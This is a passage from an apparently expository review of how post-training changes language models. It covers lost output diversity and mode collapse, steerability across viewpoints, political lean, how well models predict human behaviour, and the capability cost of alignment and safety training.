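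Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure variety without an embedding model. They have a base model read the answers one after another and measure how well it predicts the last one. If the answers are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last easy to predict. To stop gibberish from counting as variety, they multiply the result by a measure of how plausible each answer is by itself. On one set of answers that people had written to be either varied or alike, this score separated the two kinds with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, however, a set of scrambled texts scored higher than a set of coherent ones.

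### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed study of how variety changes during training is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026). The researchers tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They took 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed any reasoning text before comparing the answers.

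One checkpoint was the base model, and the other twelve came from three lines of training:

- **Reasoning line (Olmo 3 Think):** SFT on about 2.3 million worked-out answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and verifiable-reward training.
- **Instruction line (Olmo 3 Instruct):** the same three stages, but with SFT on about 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from a wider range of sources.
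- **Reinforcement learning only (RL-Zero):** six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The table gives the change in meaning diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
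| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the first two lines, the effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8, but the loss happened at different stages. In the reasoning line, SFT caused nearly all of it, probably because only two models had written the examples, and left little variety for DPO to remove. In the instruction line, more variety remained after SFT, and DPO removed much of it.

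The instruction line's SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. This suggests that broader examples can restore variety, but it doesn't show how much variety the same examples would remove from a base model.

The 93% in the third line is high largely because training had changed the RL-Zero models so little. On GSM8K, they got 50% to 61% of the problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the instruction model and 93% for the reasoning model. Diversity also varied with the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

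The study covers one family of small models, and the lines differ in several ways besides the number of models that wrote their training examples. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Lower temperatures make the most likely words even more likely, so the base model's answers would probably have been more varied at 1.0.

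Other models show a similar decline. Khoriaty and colleagues found that the older OLMo 2 7B's answers became less varied at every stage, including verifiable-reward training. Zhang and colleagues had versions of the much larger Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

SFT doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to the data whether they start out too varied or not varied enough. This fits the SFT loss, which is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the examples.

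### Similar stories in different words

In some tasks, the answers became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. The table compares stories with school mathematics.

| Measure | Stories: base | Stories: reasoning | Stories: instruction | Maths: base | Maths: reasoning | Maths: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
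| Logic | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

For stories, meaning diversity fell by 63% while the wording score more than tripled. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the post-trained models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content. Part of the increase may come from how the wording score is calculated. It pools the words of all sixteen stories, so repetition within a story lowers the score, and base models are prone to such repetition. On mathematics and one of the news summary tasks, wording also became less varied.

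Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," and printed three of the results. In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. In one, the coffee mug has lipstick on it, and in another, the coffee machine is untouched. A measure of wording would count these details as variety, but most readers would say the three stories were the same.

The study used GPT-4.1 mini to judge story quality, and it preferred the post-trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the effective number of different stories had fallen from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge never saw the sixteen stories side by side, so a competent story could beat a rambling one even if the model had already used the same plot many times. The post-trained model is therefore better for someone who asks for one story, but may not be for someone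 who asks for sixteen and picks the most original. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

### How much of the loss is only wrong answers

Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in eight attempts and makes eight different mistakes in the others. Training that eliminates the mistakes will lower its measured diversity, and nobody should miss them. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only:

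share of real narrowing = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

The share was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, and 57% to 64% for mathematics. It was 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The programming figures may be too low, because an embedding model built for ordinary sentences measures code only crudely. Stories and opinions have no wrong answers to remove, so this method can't divide up the loss for them.

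Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models when only high-quality answers are counted. Quality matters here because ten different stories, nine of them unreadable, give a reader less choice than three good ones.

Variety among correct answers is also useful in practice, because developers often improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by only 0.4. Most of that difference arises because the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison, on algebra problems, used two models that both started at about 49%. These were the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off and a model that had been through reinforcement learning only. The reinforcement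 learning model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the reasoning model.

Voting can also do harm. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the accuracy of every model, because the most common answer was often the popular misconception.

### Why training favours one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective asks for this narrowing, so that even perfect training would produce it. "Mode collapse" means that a model gives one or a few answers and neglects others that are just as good. Their argument starts from the formula for the optimum, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr). Dividing the result for answer a by the result for answer b removes Z and leaves

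π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × e^(β(r(a) − r(b)))

If a and b start out equally likely, their relative likelihood after training depends only on the gap in their rewards. A KL penalty weight of 0.001, a common setting, corresponds to β = 1,000. At that value, a gap of just 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models can easily make errors of 0.1, so the favored answer needn't be the better one.

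If a and b earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the last factor is 1. Changing β therefore cannot make an unusual correct solution more common relative to the obvious one.

When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, they stay varied only if β happens to be near the right value. In one of the paper's examples, answer a starts out 6.7 times as likely as b, but b earns 0.25 more reward. The two end up equally likely only at β = 7.6. At β = 1, answer a is still five times as likely as b, and at β = 20, b is 22 times as likely as a.

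To test the equal-reward case, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had been more likely to write from the start. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the original proportions of 1s and 2s.

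*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse in such cases to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only restrains. A model that always writes 1 gets the same reward as one that alternates, so the reward does not favor variety. During training, the answer that the model happens to give more often also gets reinforced more often.

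Both accounts would apply even if raters had no preference for conventional text. Zhang and colleagues argue that they do have one, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward an answer both for its real quality and for how typical it is, then

r(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y)

where the base model's log-probability stands in for typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

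π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality(y))

When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer, even when all are equally good. Suppose a base model tells one joke 40% of the time and three equally funny ones 20% of the time each. With α = 0.5 and β = 4, the exponent is 3, and the first joke's share rises to 73%. Raising β to 10 increases it to 96%.

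To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a preference, though typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, even when both answers are equally correct. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be used in the formula directly.

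Typicality bias can't be the main cause of the lost variety in Olmo 3. The reasoning line lost most of its variety in SFT, before any preference training, and its DPO pairs didn't come from human raters' choices. Narrow examples and the training objective are better explanations there. Raters' tastes may matter more for models such as InstructGPT that learned from people's choices.

### Randomness, and similarity between models

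A model that favours a few answers does badly at tasks that need unpredictable ones. West and Potts (2025) summarize their result in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. Their creativity test rewards originality, so base models can do better on it and still lose almost every time when a judge picks the better of two stories.

Switching between assistants may not give users much more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that post-trained models from many families, and of many sizes, give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. This similarity probably comes in part from shared training data, since many developers use answers from the same few strong models. Two assistants can still introduce the same idea in different ways, so the result is compatible with the finding by Qiu and colleagues that stock openings and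 closings clearly distinguish current models.

The similarity can spread to what people write with AI help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites experiments in which this help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and in which people wrote less varied essays with InstructGPT.

### What restores variety

In Olmo 3, the instruction line's SFT examples came from a wider range of sources than the reasoning line's, and this recovered about 40% of the diversity that the reasoning line's SFT had removed. DPO and reinforcement learning then removed this gain, and the instruction model's final answers were slightly less varied than the reasoning model's. Keeping answers varied probably requires a different kind of preference training as well as broader examples.

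GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. They choose a threshold for a good answer and, among the answers that pass it, take the one the starting model finds most likely, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

new reward(y) = r(z) + (1/β) × [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

Answers that were rarer to begin with get a larger bonus. At the theoretical optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in starting probability, so all good answers become equally likely. On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this reward produced both numbers in nearly equal proportions.

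The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each test prompt. The count was 4.0 before training and between 3.9 and 4.0 after training with two standard methods. One version of the new reward raised it to 4.1 and another to 4.6, with a margin of error of about 0.25. Answer quality also improved, according to a reward model that hadn't been used in training. However, diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under every method, including the new one. In a drug discovery task, the new reward helped a model find 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules, but it didn't clearly widen the range of chemical structures.

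Others would replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the starting model, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *The Choice of Divergence*. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that prefer rare but good answers when building training pairs, or that reward novelty directly.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest dropping the KL penalty, because the reasoning line regained some variety in reinforcement learning without it. This result is consistent with the theory that the penalty protects variety, because the penalty holds a model close to its starting point, and the reasoning model's starting point was already narrow. The gain was only 4 points, and the instruction line lost 5 points in the same kind of training, so this is a weak basis for a general recommendation.

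Users can change the prompt even though they can't retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for several answers in one reply, each with its probability, which they call verbalized sampling. They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The table gives the average diversity across the models they tested, and people's ratings on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

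| Task | Diversity: one at a time | Diversity: plain list | Diversity: with probabilities | Rating: one at a time | Rating: plain list | Rating: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the improvement, by the automated measure, comes from asking for several answers at once, since a model is unlikely to repeat a joke that is already in its reply. Asking for probabilities as well adds a smaller gain, which people noticed most in poems and stories, where a plain list had helped little. The larger models benefited more, and the smaller ones lost some quality when writing several answers in one reply. Raising the temperature also adds variety, but verbalized sampling added more at any given level of quality. Users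 who control the temperature can combine the two.

The extra step seems less useful for questions with a known set of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions of this kind. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when plainly asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

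These prompts are also evidence that post-training leaves much of the variety intact. After DPO, Tülu 3 70B kept only 24% of its base model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time, but about 67% with verbalized sampling. In another test, models asked directly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities instead, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. This is weaker evidence than the poems, because a model may be able to report which states people mention most without being able to choose among them at random.

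Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that developers can't solve the problem just by changing how a model is run. But the only such change they tried was switching off the reasoning model's reasoning, and their detailed results are less clear-cut than their summary. The diversity of the model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For one set of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model, but the summaries became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may have been new mistakes.

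## Testing whether it can still represent other people

Dierking and colleagues separate two effects of post-training. Default collapse means that a model expresses one perspective nearly every time when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Steerability loss means that the model gets worse at taking up another perspective when told to. In their example, an assistant that suggests the same kind of recipe to everyone has a narrow default, but this does little harm if it changes its suggestion when a user says they are vegan.

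A developer may want the model to have a default view, since an assistant needs some way to answer when it knows nothing about the user. A model that can't depart from its default is harder to defend, because it can serve only people who share that view. Most of the tests in the previous section repeat a neutral prompt, so they don't show whether the model can represent other views.

### Training a model towards one side

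Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The two actions reflect opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism or acceptance of hierarchy versus equal voice.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which made twelve runs per model. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They left all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects would spread to new subjects.

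Each prompt in the steerability test described one side of a question as a principle and ordered the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action for both sides.

After SFT, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all test questions. Llama followed both sides on 88% of questions before training, 27% after 48 training steps and 0.9% at the end. The results for work and family were almost the same, so the models had learned a general preference, not just answers to particular questions.

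In RLHF, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% at β = 5 to about 90% at β = 50. Disagreement among raters only partly prevented this shift. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on more than 80% of new questions, and the trained side's share of default answers was 93% at β = 1,000. With a 55–45 split, that share was 70%.

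The DPO runs suggest that a developer can give a model the default while avoiding most of the loss in its ability to represent other people. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β, but the model still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions at β = 0.5, compared with less than 25% at β = 20.

The multiple-choice figures also overstate the loss. The researchers had Llama answer in its own words and used another model to score how well it took the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the instruction went against the training, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, so the model could still argue for the side it almost never picked in the multiple-choice test.

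### "Can't" or "won't"

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but won't give that answer. To distinguish the two, Dierking and colleagues gave the model a principle and asked which of two actions matched it better, regardless of the model's own preference. A failure to follow the instruction is a "won't" if the model passes this recognition test and a "can't" if it fails the test too.

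Most failures were "can't" failures. The researchers then further trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides.

| Llama 3.1, average of twelve runs | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
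| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in its own words (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Recognition training restored steerability and mostly preserved the model's default, though in one run the trained side's share fell to 35%. Steerability returned after few training steps and extended to questions about work and family, which is easier to explain if the model had kept most of its information about the opposing view.

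The repair doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may have helped with the other. Recognition also can't be strictly necessary, because the original Llama followed both sides on more questions than it recognized. Seven of the twelve repaired models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of less than 20%, so their multiple-choice scores depend on a small part of what they might have written. The other five averaged 95% for steerability, which makes the repair more credible.

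### Steerability in released models

Dierking and colleagues warn that their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many objectives. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant when they began, and it was highly steerable on these questions, so ordinary post-training evidently doesn't have to destroy the ability to represent other people.

Post-training can weaken a model's ability to represent other people. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared released assistants from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with their base models. Each model was given a few examples of a particular person's answers, or of items from a particular data set, and had to predict the next one. The assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, which also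 included examples in the prompt, the assistants were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The assistants could therefore still use examples to identify what a task required, but they were worse at using them to override what they would otherwise predict.

Accuracy often fell only slightly. In one task, the models predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, after seeing up to 21 of that person's other answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its loss rose much more, from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Much of the damage was overconfidence in the wrong answer.

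The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, applies SFT to a base model using examples that each contain a description followed by many answers from one person or source, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the earlier ones. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned models were about as accurate as their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. Their loss was lower in 14 of the 15. SFT therefore doesn't have to reduce steerability, though these models learned to match distributions rather than hold a conversation.

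### Setting the mix of views

Restoring steerability doesn't change what users see when they ask for no particular view. For questions where several views are reasonable, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose a target q, which gives the share of answers that should express each view. Training then maximizes the usual objective minus a second penalty, with weight 1/η, for departing from that target. If p_RLHF(s) is the share that view s would have after ordinary RLHF, its share at the new optimum is

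p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

The result lies between the ordinary outcome and the target, and moves towards the target as η shrinks. Within each view, answers keep the proportions RLHF would have given them, so a developer can still reward clear writing on both sides of a question.

In the earlier example, a polite and a blunt answer started out equally likely, and ordinary RLHF raised the polite one to 99% at β = 5. With a 50–50 target and η = 1, the polite answer reaches only 70% at β = 5 and 73% at β = 50. It never passes 73.1%, however large β becomes, so increasing β alone can't eliminate the blunt answer.

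The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one model to decide which prompts call for several views and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale. In the first of two trials, the researchers rewarded competitive, success-oriented answers and set a target distribution for attitudes to hierarchy. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second trial, the two aims partly conflicted, and the divergence fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.12 to 0.67.

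To save computation, this version compares the target with the combined answers to all the relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target with completely one-sided answers to every question, if half of them favoured each side. The trials also didn't measure steerability, and the method doesn't specify who should choose the target.

### Whose opinions assistants express

Most studies of political opinion in language models find that assistants lean left, and post-training is a plausible cause. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models near the political centre and assistants further left. Changing the prompt did not move the assistants to the other side of the spectrum.

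A score near the centre doesn't prove that a base model has no political lean, because erratic answers also average out near zero. The same study reports large uncertainty for base models, which gave poorer-quality answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put sample answers in the prompt, because Llama and OLMo base models otherwise didn't answer "yes" or "no". In this test, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on some. For example, it reversed the lean of two Llama models on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

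Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through its training. They used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating the prompts. Like the finished assistant, the base model already leaned towards more social welfare and environmental protection and against restrictive migration policy, though its answers were less consistent.

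They also classified samples of the training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. Only 2% to 3% of the post-training examples had any clear lean, compared with 5% to 6% of the pretraining documents. Across eight policy areas, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their data (0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after SFT). Eight areas is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that changing the data would change the model. For Olmo 3, at least, pretraining set the direction of the model's political lean, and post-training mostly made that lean stronger or more consistent.

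Dierking and colleagues also used 719 American survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before any one-sided training, their starting model gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the test questions. When told to follow each group, it could do so for both on only 46%, and it recognized both groups' answers on 13%. After one-sided SFT and then recognition training, it followed both on 66%, so training could at least partly fix its original difficulty.

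These tests define a group's view as the answer most of its members gave. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does the same and acknowledges that this hides disagreement within the group. A model could score perfectly and still give every conservative the same views.

A left–right scale also misses much of what models favour. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models respond to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most of the models supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. On the cultural questions in CDEval, Llama 3.1 initially preferred equal voice to hierarchy, cooperation to competition, and enjoyment to restraint.

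### Predicting what people do

Representing someone involves predicting their behaviour as well as their opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict behaviour, using Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "bunkpunk" are English words. The model reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the participant's next response.

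Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The difference averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small, so the result is more impressive for its consistency than its size. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the assistant about 53% of the time.

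The gap between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models in predicting people grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, which suggests that post-training increasingly cancels gains from better pretraining, at least at one company. The wider gap doesn't mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

One possible explanation is that assistants are too deterministic. If 60% of people choose the left option and a model gives it a 99% probability, the model will predict the other 40% of responses badly. But its top choice would still be the most common human one, so its accuracy should not fall. Binz and colleagues measured accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that it fell too. Greater determinism may contribute, but post-training must also have changed which response the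 models rated most likely.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason with shortcuts that lead to errors, and training a model to give correct answers discourages those shortcuts. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Such details may make a simulated population look more realistic without helping to predict any one person's behavior.

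Post-training can also make a model more human-like when that is the goal. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on 10.7 million human choices from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. This training improved its predictions of people on experiments outside the training data by an average d of 0.28. That is twice the average loss from reasoning training, though the estimate is uncertain (standard error 0.10).

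Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models in the same way. All fourteen beat Qwen3-14B, the best base model in the study without this training, on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three beat it on eighteen new experiments. The comparison is demanding because most of the fourteen were much smaller than Qwen3-14B, but the results suggest that training on human choices helps most with the kinds of experiment it covers.

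Critics have suggested that such models just continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet hid from the models what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned, so the models had been using more than those patterns.

### When a base model is the better choice

These results might suggest using a base model for any simulation of people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a more complicated picture. They combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and measured how closely models predicted the share of people who chose each answer. In simplified form, the score is

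S = 100 × (1 − distance from the human shares / distance of an even split from the human shares)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming an even split scores 0. If people divide 70–30 and a model predicts 95–5, it scores −25. If people divide 95–5 and the model predicts 100–0, it scores 89. A model that exaggerates the majority therefore scores well when most people agree, but it can do worse than assuming an even split when they are more divided.

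Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it on questions where they were most divided. Overall, the larger assistants still did better than their base models. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. Centaur also improved on its base model but scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B assistant.

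The way predictions were obtained explains part of the difference from Psych-201. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but had the assistants state percentages, because the assistants did better that way. An assistant may correctly estimate that 30% of people would choose an answer, yet almost never choose it when simulating a respondent. A large assistant may be better for estimating public opinion, but simulating a thousand respondents requires a model whose own answers vary as people's do.

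*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Its advantage remained when both models received the same plain text, so the chat template wasn't responsible.

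In one-round games, the post-trained model predicted people's choices better about four times as often as the base model did, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. Post-trained models also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that people's one-off choices are often close to what theory recommends, and that post-training moves predictions towards those recommendations. Over several rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and remember who misled them, and base models predict this better. The human players were all facing language models, mostly without knowing it, so the results may not carry over fully to games between people.

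*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) likewise favours base models for simulations that generate text, but recommends checking synthetic respondents against real population data before relying on them. The check matters most for groups defined by belief. In SimBench, the leading models' scores fell by 9.9 points when they predicted the answers of people with a given level of religious practice and by 5.0 points for political groups, compared with 1.2 points for men or women.

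## Testing for lost capability, and telling loss from suppression

Post-training can make a model worse at tasks such as mathematics, coding or reading comprehension. Researchers call this the alignment tax and measure it as a fall in benchmark scores. The size of the fall depends on which earlier model they use for comparison. A lower score doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or has only stopped using it.

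### How the baseline decides the answer

The usual definition is

alignment tax = score before training − score after training

Comparing the final model with the base model measures the capability lost over all of post-training, while comparing the models just before and after one stage measures the loss from that stage. A developer choosing between datasets needs a third comparison, with a model trained on other data using the same amount of computing power.

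*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures showing how much this matters. The researchers started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that others had made from the assistant Qwen-32B-Instruct. They then ran SFT for five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The SafeChain dataset had long reasoning before each refusal, while the DirectRefusal dataset had the same short reasoning before every refusal.

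| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

The SafeChain model scored 7.09 points lower than the reasoning model and 15.55 points higher than the original assistant. Neither figure measures how much capability post-training as a whole removes, because Qwen-32B-Instruct was already an assistant and the comparison includes no base model.

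Papers don't always keep these baselines apart. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as a loss relative to the pretrained model, but in their experiments measure it relative to models that were already assistants.

### InstructGPT's losses

In 2022, OpenAI found that RLHF had made early versions of InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. The models also got worse at translating French to English. The losses were especially clear when the prompt contained worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use more capable models that hadn't been through alignment training.

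Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. If J(π) is the usual RLHF objective, the new one is

J(π) + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining texts x

with γ = 27.8. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning samples. This reduced the losses on all the tests and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and contractors liked the answers just as much. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

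Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix, didn't work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual 0.02. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. A likely reason is that few of the prompts used in reinforcement learning resembled the tests, whereas pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 could do.

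### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues call the loss in their experiment the "safety tax" and conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. After safety training on DirectRefusal, the model solved 4 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, down from 12.

The safety stage contained only harmful prompts, so the model did not practice solving problems while it learned to refuse. DirectRefusal may also have taught it to cut its reasoning short on every subject. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. Repeating the same reasoning a thousand times may have done more harm than keeping it short.

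The loss of capability also varied between models in ways that had little to do with how much safer they became. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled what the model already wrote. LIMO-32B lost eight points on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

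Newer safety methods reduce capability less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared six ways of making a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model safer. Before this training, the model averaged 65.50 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Afterwards it averaged between 59.95 and 63.49 with five existing methods and 64.82 with SAVeR², which rewards safe reasoning and mixes in ordinary problems. The 14-billion-parameter version gained half a point with SAVeR².

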